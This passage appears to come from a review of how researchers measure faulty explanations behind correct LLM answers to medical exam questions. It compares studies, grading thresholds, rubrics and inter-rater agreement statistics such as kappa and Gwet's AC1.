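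The same team tested GPT-4V in October 2023 on 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students. It got 95 right. A doctor with 35 years' experience in internal medicine, a nurse and a third-year medical student graded the explanations for those 95 answers. They judged 20 of them (21%) not comprehensive, meaning that the explanation didn't cover all the evidence leading to the answer.

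The graders also compared each GPT-4V explanation with one that AMBOSS's experts had written, without knowing which was which or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. For the 95 correct answers, they called 61 comparisons a tie, preferred the expert's explanation in 19 and preferred GPT-4V's in 15. For the 55 wrong answers, they preferred the expert's explanation 47 times and never preferred GPT-4V's.

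Two teams studied the same model, partly in the same month, and formed rather different impressions of its explanations. They used different questions, but their instructions to graders probably matter more. Yang and colleagues' graders looked for misread images, invented facts and reasoning errors only in the wrong answers. For the right answers, they recorded what the explanation included. An explanation that covered all the evidence but miscounted the scans in the picture could pass as comprehensive, whereas Jin and colleagues' physicians would have marked it down. The 21% is a rate of incompleteness, and the share of right answers with an error in the explanation could be higher or lower.

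### Studies that report all four cells

Chau, Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Chatbot Responses to Text-Based Multiple-Choice Questions*, sorted every response by whether the answer was right and whether the explanation was. Between January and March 2024, they gave three models 191 questions on restoring and replacing teeth, taken from preparation books for the US and UK dental licensing exams and excluding any with figures or tables. Two dental specialists graded the explanations for accuracy, relevance and completeness. Partly correct explanations counted as faulty.

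| Model | Right answer, sound explanation | Right answer, faulty explanation | Wrong answer, sound explanation | Wrong answer, faulty explanation | Faulty share of right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 111 | 14 | 22 | 44 | 11.2% |
| Claude-2 | 71 | 10 | 29 | 81 | 12.3% |
| Llama-2 | 46 | 4 | 20 | 121 | 8.0% |

(Claude-2's cells add up to 81 right answers, although the paper elsewhere counts 80.)

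GPT-4's 11.2% is just below the 12% to 21% range for GPT-4V without its image descriptions. Llama-2 had the lowest share of faulty explanations among its right answers, even though it got only about a quarter of the questions right. Four faults in 50 answers are too few to conclude that it explained its right answers better than GPT-4 did. A low share doesn't mean a model is good, because the calculation leaves out every question it got wrong.

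Wrong answers with sound explanations should be rare on exam questions, yet for all three models they outnumber right answers with faulty explanations. A third of GPT-4's wrong answers had sound explanations. Chau and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the answer keys may be open to dispute, or the specialists may have given credit for accurate, relevant text even when it didn't support the model's chosen option. If they were that lenient with wrong answers, they were probably lenient with right ones too, in which case 11.2% is too low.

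Pavone, Palmieri and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the ChatGPT Large Language Model*, gave 100 questions from a European training programme in gynaecological keyhole surgery to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 59 correctly. Two gynaecological surgeons graded the explanations, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated 64 explanations as comprehensive, 6 as correct but lacking detail, 20 as a mixture of correct and incorrect, and 10 as completely inaccurate. The study doesn't cross-tabulate these ratings with whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how many of the 59 correct answers had faulty explanations.

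There were more comprehensive explanations than right answers, so at least five wrong answers must have had a comprehensive explanation. Anywhere from 0% to 61% of right answers could have had a faulty explanation, given the published totals. The rate would be 0% if all 36 weaker explanations belonged to the 41 wrong answers, and 61% if all 36 belonged to right answers. The study is now useful mainly as a record of an early model and as an example of a table that leaves out the breakdown readers need.

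### A task with almost no gap

The lowest rate comes from yes/no questions about whether the abstract of a clinical trial reports what it should, such as the number of participants in each group. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) tested models on these questions in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, work first published in French in 2024. Their best model, Mixtral-8x22B, was right 85% of the time when it saw five worked examples and wrote an explanation before its answer.

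They then sampled 100 of its right answers, half "yes" and half "no", and judged 99 of the explanations correct, meaning consistent with the abstract, the question and the answer.

This result depends heavily on the task. The abstract contains all the information required, so a good explanation can quote the relevant sentence or point out that there isn't one. The task doesn't require recalling how syphilis affects the pupil or ruling out a rival diagnosis. One PhD student without specialist training in biomedicine graded all 100 explanations. That is less of a problem here than it would be for diagnosis, because anyone who understands trial reports can check whether an abstract mentions blinding.

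The standard was also loose in places. One explanation that Laï-king and Paroubek present as helpful first states that the abstract does not explicitly mention who was eligible for the trial, then infers that the participants were children of parents with a history of depression and answers "yes". The experts also annotated it "yes", but a stricter grader might ask why an inference is enough when the question is whether the abstract mentions something.

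### Right diagnosis, poor list of alternatives

Some researchers test whether a model that reaches the right diagnosis can also do the earlier work that a sound explanation would draw on, without grading the explanation itself. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and the team did its analyses during 2025. Each case unfolded in stages, with the model giving a differential diagnosis, then choosing tests, then making a final diagnosis and planning treatment. Medical students scored the responses against the manual's answer key, one student per response.

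A response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Under this rule, failure rates for the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports rates above 80% for every model, compared with below 40% for the final diagnosis.

The scoring rule exaggerates a real contrast, because one omission or one extra disease fails the whole list. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10) and fail the other 80%. Rao and colleagues' regression, which uses a measure of accuracy that seems to give partial credit, puts the differential diagnosis only about 21 percentage points below the final diagnosis, though this is still the biggest difference between any two stages.

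News reports have sometimes mixed the two measures. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) says that models got the final diagnosis right in more than 90% of cases but failed the differential in more than 80%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with final-diagnosis failure rates of up to 40% unless it includes partial credit. In the accompanying interview, Marc Succi, who led the study, said that models' differential diagnosis had improved little since his group first used the same questions in February 2023. He argued that a model can reach the right diagnosis at too high a cost, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests.

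Rao and colleagues switched off the optional reasoning settings, so the models might produce better lists with those settings on. Results also look very different on a more forgiving scale. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, published in March 2026, evaluated a system used in African primary care and rated its differential reasoning as strong in 83% of 1,469 responses, partial in 15% and seriously deficient in 1.6%. The clinician had already proposed a diagnosis, and the system could earn the top rating by correctly agreeing with it, which is easier than building a list from scratch.

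These figures are relevant because explaining a diagnosis properly often means ruling out other diagnoses, and a model that leaves a disease off its list is unlikely to explain later why the patient doesn't have it. However, none of the figures measures how often explanations are faulty.

### Which facts in the case mattered

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) examined which facts a model relies on. Between March and May 2025, 36 physician trainees answered exam questions about patients and labelled each sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The team kept labels only from trainees who had answered the question correctly, which left 1,300 questions.

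For three open-weight models, the team used ContextCite, a method that estimates how much each input sentence contributed to the output. They asked GPT-4o to label the sentences itself. The models' choices matched the trainees' labels 65.9% of the time for Llama-70B, 56.2% for Qwen-14B, 47.7% for GPT-4o and 44.9% for Qwen-72B. Models often focused on an extreme laboratory value that was irrelevant to the question.

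The team then removed every sentence that the trainees had not marked as highly relevant and asked the questions again. They defined a "spurious rate" as follows:

spurious rate = (questions right with the full case but wrong with the shortened one) / (questions right with the full case)

GPT-4o gave correct answers with faulty explanations at a rate of 2.1% to 6.5%, depending on the set of questions. Qwen-14B, the smallest model, had rates from 8.8% to 18.5%. Hao and colleagues think these answers may have depended on information a human would ignore.

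That may be too harsh on the models. Trainees were instructed to use "low relevance" for details that might help rule out alternatives but weren't essential. A model that used such a detail to exclude a rival diagnosis would be doing what graders usually want, but it would still add to the spurious rate if its answer changed. Some answers probably also changed by chance, since models often answer the same question differently when asked again. Shortening the cases also helped more often than it hurt. GPT-4o's accuracy on the JAMA questions rose by 10.2 percentage points.

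This experiment tests how changing the input affects the answer, which a clinician's grade does not. It can therefore show that the answer depends on odd facts even when the written explanation is faultless, but it can't identify false statements in the explanation.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The best evidence on a newer model comes from orthopaedics. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) tested GPT-5 on 203 questions from a US exam for orthopaedic trainees in August 2025. They asked it for an answer, brief reasoning and one supporting reference. GPT-5 got 159 right (78.3%), while fifth-year trainees averaged 73%. A single reviewer compared its reasoning for 44 randomly chosen right answers with the official explanations. The reasoning got full marks for 42 answers, partial credit for one and no credit for one.

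That is a fault rate of 4.5%, far below the rates for GPT-4V and less than half of GPT-4's rate in the dental study. With only 44 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. Seventeen of the 44 questions included images, and at least 15 of those got full marks, which would be a big improvement on GPT-4V. But the reviewer scored the reasoning as a whole and didn't separately grade how the model read the images, so some misread images may have gone unrecorded.

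The references were much worse. Seven of the 44 right answers (15.9%) cited a source that the reviewer couldn't find or that didn't support the claim, as did half of the wrong answers. GPT-5's explanations of its right answers were nearly all sound if we leave out the references, but if we count them, between seven and nine of the 44 were faulty (16% to 20%). For a doctor who wants to check a claim before acting on it, a false reference is a serious fault even if the argument is good.

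GPT-5 also looks weaker on coverage. *MedGuideX*, a May 2026 paper that introduces a small medical model of the same name, reports that GPT-5 reproduced only 50.78% of the reasoning steps in explanations written by clinicians, compared with 62.77% for the new model. Two physicians also judged the quality of the models' explanations in pairs, using 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Using only correct diagnoses is a good way to keep the answer from influencing the comparison, but the results rank the explanations and don't show how many were faulty. GPT-5's 50.78% is compatible with the orthopaedic result, since a short explanation can be sound without including every step a clinician wrote down.

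Most studies of recent models don't have clinicians grade the right answers. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, a 2026 study, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. A physician and a medical student reviewed only the incorrect responses. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they reviewed about 22 responses, and nobody graded the explanations for the roughly 771 right answers. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025), DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, got 93 of 100 MedQA questions right, and the analysis again concentrated on the seven it got wrong.

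As a model's accuracy rises, correct answers with faulty explanations make up a larger share of the remaining problems. Suppose a model scored 96.5% on an exam and 4.5% of its correct answers had faulty explanations, the rate found for GPT-5. About 4.3% of all questions would then have a correct answer with a faulty explanation, and 3.5% would have a wrong answer. Studying errors first makes sense when the goal is to improve a model's score, but reviewing only the errors would miss more than half of the problem questions.

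*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study of Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in the health professions, audited the explanations for 238 correct answers from GPT-5.2. However, other language models labelled the explanations, and no clinician validated the labels.

So the gap has probably narrowed for text questions, but there is little evidence. No one seems to have published a clinician-graded rate of faulty explanations among the correct answers of a leading model released in 2026. Problems are still most likely with images. In *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy*, published in May 2026, ChatGPT-5.1 was the best of four models tested in late 2025, but it still got about a quarter of the image questions wrong. In a 2025 study of heart tracings, two clinicians judged more than half of Gemini 2.5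 Pro's explanations completely incorrect, though they graded explanations of right and wrong answers together.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

A reader who wants one number might be tempted to combine the studies.

| Study | Model and test date | Right answers graded | Graders | What counted as a fault | Faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V, October 2023 and March 2024 | 169 | Nine physicians, one per question | A flaw in any of three parts | 35.5% |
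| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4V, October 2023 | 95 | Doctor, nurse and medical student | Not comprehensive | 21% |
| Chau and colleagues | GPT-4, early 2024 | 125 | Two dental specialists | Inaccurate, irrelevant or incomplete | 11.2% |
| Singh and Chandrasekhar | GPT-5, August 2025 | 44 | One reviewer | Less than full agreement with the official explanation | 4.5% |
| Laï-king and Paroubek | Mixtral-8x22B, published 2024 | 100 | One PhD student | Inconsistent with the abstract, question or answer | 1% |

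Across all rows, 97 of 533 correct answers came with faulty explanations, or 18%. Without the trial reports, the share is 22%. Both figures mostly reflect how many answers each team graded, so neither describes any model.

More data wouldn't fix this because the five teams counted different things, as the last two columns show. An explanation can fail on any of three parts if graders score each separately, but it can pass with a false statement if they judge only whether it is comprehensive. Counting partly correct explanations as faulty also raises the rate. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, has the lowest rate if we exclude the trial reports, but its questions and grading also differed from those for the older models, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to better explanations.

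The studies also use different graders. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) points out that most studies use small panels of physicians, often from a single institution or specialty, so it is unclear whether other graders would have reached the same findings. Statistical methods for combining studies can allow for random differences between samples, but they can't convert a measure of completeness into a measure of accuracy.

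Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the questions, graders and threshold stay the same. For example, Chau and colleagues' table supports the claim that GPT-4 gave more correct answers with sound explanations than Claude-2 did (111 against 71). To find out whether explanations have improved since GPT-4V, researchers could give the same 207 picture questions to a current model and have the same physicians grade both sets of explanations without knowing which model wrote them. Jin and colleagues have published their annotations, so the GPT-4V half of that comparison is already available, but the quiz questions and answers have been online long enough that a newer model may have learned them.

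## Where is the line between acceptable and unacceptable drawn?

Each team in the table above set its own threshold for calling an explanation faulty. A different threshold can change a study's result even if the grades stay the same.

### One set of grades, two results

In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), researchers showed electrocardiogram images to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each model how likely a heart attack was and why. An emergency physician and a cardiologist separately graded a sample of the explanations, then agreed on a final grade for each.

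| | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 release) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully correct | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 37 (32.4%) |
| Partially correct | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 5 of 37 (13.5%) |
| Completely incorrect | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 20 of 37 (54.1%) |
| **Acceptable, if only "fully correct" passes** | 5% | 32.4% |
| **Acceptable, if "partially correct" also passes** | 42.5% | 45.9% |

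Gemini's rate is more than six times GPT-4o's under the strict standard, but only 3.4 percentage points separate the models under the lenient one, a difference that means little with about 40 explanations each. The threshold therefore affects both how good each model looks and whether Gemini seems to explain better than GPT-4o.

These percentages cover right and wrong answers together. For each model, the researchers picked ten heart attacks it found, ten it missed, ten false alarms and ten correct all-clears, except that Gemini had missed only seven heart attacks. About half the answers were therefore right by design. The study doesn't give separate grades for these, but its totals set a minimum for how many had faulty explanations. Only two of GPT-4o's explanations were fully correct, so at least 18 of its 20 right answers (90%) had a faulty explanation by the strict standard. For Gemini,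 the minimum is 8 of 20 (40%). By the lenient standard, it is 3 of 20 (15%) for both models.

### Five kinds of fault

A label like "partially correct" can cover very different faults. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 68-year-old woman who takes the heart drug digoxin and has yellow-tinged vision, nausea and palpitations, which together suggest digoxin poisoning. Her potassium is low, she recently increased her dose of furosemide (a drug that makes the body lose water and salts), and she has been taking the antibiotic azithromycin for a cold. The case also mentions that she finds the ward noisy.

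If a model correctly answers "digoxin poisoning", its explanation could still be wrong in at least five ways. The last column shows where a physician would most naturally take off marks on the scale Ding and colleagues used to check explanations.

| Fault | Example | Where it would cost marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False fact | Says that low potassium protects against digoxin | Medical correctness (0–2) |
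| Missing step | Blames furosemide but doesn't say that it lowers potassium | Reasoning structure (0–1) |
| Unexcluded alternative | Never considers that azithromycin alone could cause the nausea | Information sufficiency (0–1) |
| Irrelevant addition | Discusses the noisy ward | Perhaps clinical usefulness (0–2) |
| Invented finding | Quotes a digoxin blood level, though the case doesn't give one | Medical correctness (0–2) |

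The fifth part of the scale is terminology, also scored from 0 to 2. No part specifically covers irrelevant or invented content, so a physician has to score those faults under other parts.

Ding and colleagues had 160 physicians check a language model's explanations for Chinese multiple-choice questions, then trained their own model, SafeMed-R1, on the results. The physicians had to rewrite any explanation that got less than full marks, and they discarded questions whose marked answer was wrong. They revised 16% of the explanations and left 81% unedited. Rejecting only explanations that scored 0 for medical correctness would have excluded about 0.44%.

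About 94% of explanations got a 1 for reasoning structure, and about 95% got a 1 for information sufficiency. In the grading guide, 1 is the top mark for both, although the article's main text describes these scores as a weakness. The editing figures support the guide, because physicians would have had to rewrite nearly every explanation if a 1 had meant a shortfall.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, divided invented findings into minor and major ones. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama-3 on notes from a hospital in Taiwan to sort patients into the five classes that anaesthetists use to describe how ill someone is before surgery. Two anaesthetists compared 40 of the model's explanations with the patients' notes, without seeing which class it had chosen. An invention counted as "minor" if the unsupported detail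 didn't affect the reasoning about the class, and "major" if it was clinically incorrect or could mislead someone about the class. Of the two graders' combined ratings, 86.25% were for no invention, 7.5% for a minor one and 6.25% for a major one. The acceptable share is therefore 86.25%, or 93.75% if minor inventions are allowed. The graders also answered yes or no to whether each explanation fitted the principles of the classification, and 91.25% of their answers were yes.

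Under this rule, the same invention can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the patient. Wrongly adding that a patient smokes raises the class of an otherwise healthy person but not that of someone with severe heart failure. The rule also depends on readers using the explanation only to assign the class. An invented penicillin allergy wouldn't change the class, so it would probably count as minor, yet it could lead the anaesthetist to give a less suitable antibiotic.

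### Weighting faults by risk

Another approach is to decide in advance how much each point matters. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, had clinicians write five difficult cases and an ideal response to each. The clinicians broke these responses into 184 criteria and weighted each from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A model's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. Graders marked whole responses, including advice on treatment, so the results don't give a fault rate for explanations of correct answers.

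| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The models met most of the trivial criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones, and no model met 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Ismail and colleagues overstate this result when they call it an inversion of clinical priority, because the models did about as badly on criteria weighted 3 and 4 as on those weighted 5. The drop comes between the 11 lightest criteria and all the rest. The models also met nearly all the criteria on style and following instructions, so the light criteria were probably mostly about format. The table does show that a well-presented response can lack most of the medical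 content the clinicians wanted.

The rates are low partly because the team kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. One case, about a woman with severe asthma, a twin pregnancy and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. In the other four cases, all three models missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%.

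That case also shows that the line depends heavily on who writes the criteria. All three models treated the blood-pressure drug labetalol as simply contraindicated, because it can narrow the airways. The criterion required them to call asthma a relative contraindication, meaning that a doctor may still give the drug if the benefit outweighs the risk. Under this rubric, the flat warning was a critical failure, though another clinician might accept it as the cautious choice.

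Weighting the criteria made little difference to the overall score. With all five cases pooled, Claude scored 45.1% when each criterion counted equally and 42.7% when the weights were applied, because 108 of the 184 criteria had the top weight and together carried 70% of the available points. Weighting also lets a model make up for a dangerous omission, since meeting five trivial criteria earns as many points as meeting one critical one. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend capping the score of any response with a safety-critical omission.

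*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to specific errors, such as altering a laboratory value or misusing a diagnostic threshold. A response with any listed safety-critical error gets no points for that question. The list, like any such list, covers only the errors its writers foresaw.

### The dispute over long lists

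Weights and caps don't deal with a response that contains everything important along with a lot that is unimportant. This problem is central to an argument about the *Science* paper in which an OpenAI model outscored physicians. The paper's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview on five cases about what to do next for a patient. The cases and scoring rubrics came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The median score was 86% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources such as internet searches. In the *Science* version, o1-preview's score is 89%.

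In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the newsletter writer allenlimd objected in a letter to *Science* that this rubric rewards answers that list many items. One question asks how to investigate unexplained weight loss and offers 19 points across 22 items. Suggesting an abdominal scan earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. Graders deduct no points for unnecessary or wrong tests. allenlimd acknowledges one exception, a question on antibiotics with options that score zero.

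The choice of penalty for useless tests can determine whether a physician or a model scores higher. Suppose 20 tests would be useful and each earns one point. A physician lists only eight of them, while a model lists 40 tests, of which 16 are useful. With no penalty, the model wins 16 to 8. If it loses half a point for each of its 24 useless tests, the physician wins 8 to 4. At a third of a point, they tie. No single penalty suits both an extra blood test and an extra bone marrow biopsy.

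The letter's other evidence is weaker. It describes a Crohn disease case in which o1-preview scored 1 out of 2 despite proposing more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. That score comes from a different experiment with a different scale, and the plan did not get full marks.

The letter also argues that the model's advantage is largest where the scoring rewards lists and small where it requires focused judgement. One of its examples of focused judgement is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that a response included. That measure also rewards long lists, since nobody lost marks for extra diagnoses, yet o1-preview had no significant advantage on it. Another is a set of six diagnostic cases on which the model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources. That difference isn't small, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

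Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length directly by telling two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to write concise, ordinary or detailed responses. Scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every 1,000 extra characters of Chinese text. At that rate, the 52-point gap between o1-preview and the physicians would require about 9,000 extra characters. The comparison is rough, because the rubrics differ and because Zhao and colleagues' rule on safety errors may limit the scores of long responses. Detailed responses may also have earned some of their extra points by being better. Still, length probably explains some of the gap but not most of it. GPT-4 scored 42% under the rubric used for o1-preview and the physicians, which also suggests that fluency alone wasn't enough to score well.

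Brodeur and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly, and their preprint doesn't list response length among its limitations. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI at Imperial College London, praised the study's "validated rubrics" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. But the management rubric, like the Clinical Reasoning Task checklist for trainees, was designed for people and lets a model gain points by writing more.

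Some newer rubrics penalise excess. The one in *CLR-voyance* (2026) deducts points for unjustified confidence in a diagnosis and for aggressive treatment without support. A rubric that only adds points would give full marks to an explanation of an exam answer that recites everything known about a disease and happens to include the decisive finding, even if a reader couldn't tell which finding decided the question.

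### Should the threshold depend on the use?

A student, a ward doctor and a safety reviewer could each need different things from the explanation of the digoxin case.

The student can't be expected to notice what is missing. If the explanation attributes the problem to furosemide without mentioning potassium, the student may learn that the two drugs are dangerous together but not why, and won't recognise the same danger with another drug that lowers potassium. Ruling out alternatives is also much of what the student needs to learn. For teaching, it therefore makes sense to accept only explanations with no faults. Ding and colleagues did this for their training data, and a model learning from examples is in a similar position to the student.

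A doctor deciding on treatment can usually fill in the missing step about potassium. The invented blood level is far more dangerous, because it looks like a result from the patient's record and the doctor might act on it without checking. Irrelevant material is also a bigger problem for a busy doctor than for a student, because it can hide a warning. The threshold for decision support should therefore depend on whether a fault could change what the doctor does next. The anaesthesia study's split between minor and major is close to this, but it covers only one decision.

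A safety reviewer wants to know how often a model writes something that could seriously hurt a patient. The reviewer can pass a clumsy explanation but should fail an otherwise excellent one if it contains a single dangerous sentence. A cap like Zhao and colleagues' suits this purpose better than an average score, which is of little use here. The reviewer also has to count dangerous omissions, such as failing to warn that the patient should stop taking digoxin until a doctor has checked her.

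There are good reasons to be wary of letting an explanation's intended use set the threshold. A developer could wait until it has seen the grades and then choose the use that makes its model look best. An explanation written for one use may also be put to another, as when a junior doctor treats a patient using something written for students. And some facts matter for every use, such as the fact that low potassium makes digoxin more dangerous.

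These objections are strongest against grading separately for each use. They are weaker if clinicians record every fault once, along with the decisions it could affect, and researchers then apply thresholds they published beforehand. The invented penicillin allergy would then be recorded as a danger to prescribing, even if the study was only about the patient's class. This can't be done with the grades for the heart tracings. A teacher could reasonably use the strict figures, but a cardiologist can't get a threshold for decision support from either cut, because "partially correct" could mean a misnamed wave that changes nothing or a missed sign that the patient needs immediate treatment.

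## How closely do clinicians agree?

A fault rate means more if a second clinician would have found roughly the same one. To check this, researchers have two or more clinicians grade the same items independently, then calculate inter-rater agreement. The choice among the several available statistics matters because the same grades can score 0.27 on one and 0.86 on another.

### One hundred explanations, two graders

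Suppose two clinicians each accept or reject the same 100 explanations, with these results:

| | Clinician B accepts | Clinician B rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Clinician A accepts** | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| **Clinician A rejects** | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total** | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items that get the same verdict from both clinicians, which is 88% here. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the explanations. If each clinician had accepted 91 explanations at random, they would still have agreed on about 84.

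Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. In the example, both graders would accept by chance with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828, and both would reject with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008. So p_e is 0.836, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27.

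Now suppose the explanations are worse and each clinician accepts only 50. They again agree on 88, both accepting 44 and both rejecting 44. Chance agreement falls to 0.5, so kappa is 0.38 / 0.5 = 0.76. The clinicians disagree about 12 explanations in both cases, but kappa is almost three times as high in the second.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, that avoids this drop. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

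AC1 = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = [1 / (q − 1)] × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

In this formula, q is the number of categories and π_k is the average share of items that the two graders put in category k. With two categories, p_e is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average acceptance rate. In the first case p_e is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164, and AC1 is (0.88 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or about 0.86. In the second case p_e is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa.

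The two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa's chance term is the agreement two graders would reach if each assigned verdicts at random at their usual rates. Gwet assumed that graders guess only on the items they find hard, so Gwet's chance term is small when nearly everything passes. Which assumption is closer to the truth can't be determined from the grades alone.

Each clinician rejected nine explanations, but only three were the same, so when one clinician rejected an explanation, the other did so only a third of the time. This is why kappa is low, and a developer who asked each clinician which explanations to fix would get two quite different lists. AC1 is high because both clinicians accepted most of the explanations. The fault rate is 9% according to either clinician, but it would be 3% if both had to reject an explanation and 15% if one rejection were enough. In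 the second case, the same two rules give 44% and 56%, a much smaller relative difference.

AC1 can be high even if the graders never reject the same explanation. Suppose each clinician rejects six explanations, with no overlap. Percent agreement is still 88% and AC1 is still 0.86, but kappa is −0.06. AC1 alone can't distinguish this case from the first one.

### Why right answers tend to produce a low kappa

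Explanations of right answers usually resemble the first case, because most of them pass. In Chau and colleagues' dental study, 30% of GPT-4's explanations were faulty overall, compared with 11% of those for right answers. On the orthopaedic exam, 4.5% of GPT-5's explanations for right answers were faulty. Leaving out wrong answers removes many of the bad explanations that graders would easily have agreed on.

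This lowers kappa even if the graders are just as good. The table shows what would happen at those three fault rates if two clinicians each gave the wrong verdict on a random 5% of explanations, regardless of quality.

| Share of explanations that are really faulty | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 90.5% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 11% | 90.5% | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 4.5% | 90.5% | 0.42 | 0.89 |

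Kappa falls by almost half, while AC1 rises slightly. The fall in kappa reflects a real problem. Out of 1,000 explanations in the last row, 45 are faulty, and each clinician correctly rejects about 43 of them. Each also wrongly rejects about 48 of the 955 sound ones, so more than half of the rejections are mistakes, although nearly all of the acceptances are correct.

A low kappa on right answers is good reason to doubt individual rejections, but it is weak evidence that the graders were careless. If models keep improving and graders don't, kappa will tend to fall.

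### Statistics for scales and larger panels

Many studies use more than two categories. Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, so "correct" against "partially correct" counts as much as "correct" against "incorrect". Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, a common choice, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two grades. On a three-point scale, a two-point disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

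Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, even when some grades are missing, and researchers can choose a measure of disagreement that suits the scale. For the first case above, it gives 0.27, as kappa does.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). *Development of a new valid and reliable microsurgical skill assessment scale*, a study of eye surgeons in training, defines it as a ratio of variances:

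ICC = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance within items)

The variance within items comes from graders giving different scores to the same item. Suppose this variance is 1. If the variance in quality between items is 4, the ICC is 0.8. If it is only 1, the ICC is 0.5, even though the graders differ by as much as before. Like kappa, the ICC can therefore be low because the explanations are all about equally good.

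There are also several versions of the ICC. An absolute-agreement ICC goes down if one grader is always a point harsher than the other, while a consistency ICC doesn't. This constant difference may not matter for ranking models, but in a study with a pass mark it can cause many acceptable explanations to be graded as faulty. The ICC can also describe either a single grader's scores or the average of several graders' scores, which is more reliable. Many studies report an ICC without saying which version they used. *Integrated care pathways on dementia in Italy*, which had two people assess care documents, specifies a single-rating, absolute-agreement ICC from a two-way random-effects model, which treats the two raters as a sample of possible raters.

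### Published figures

Few studies report agreement on explanations, so this section compares them with studies of answers and longer documents. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians mark five models' short answers to 200 questions. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. In *CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the reasoning and final diagnoses that GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 gave for rare cases.

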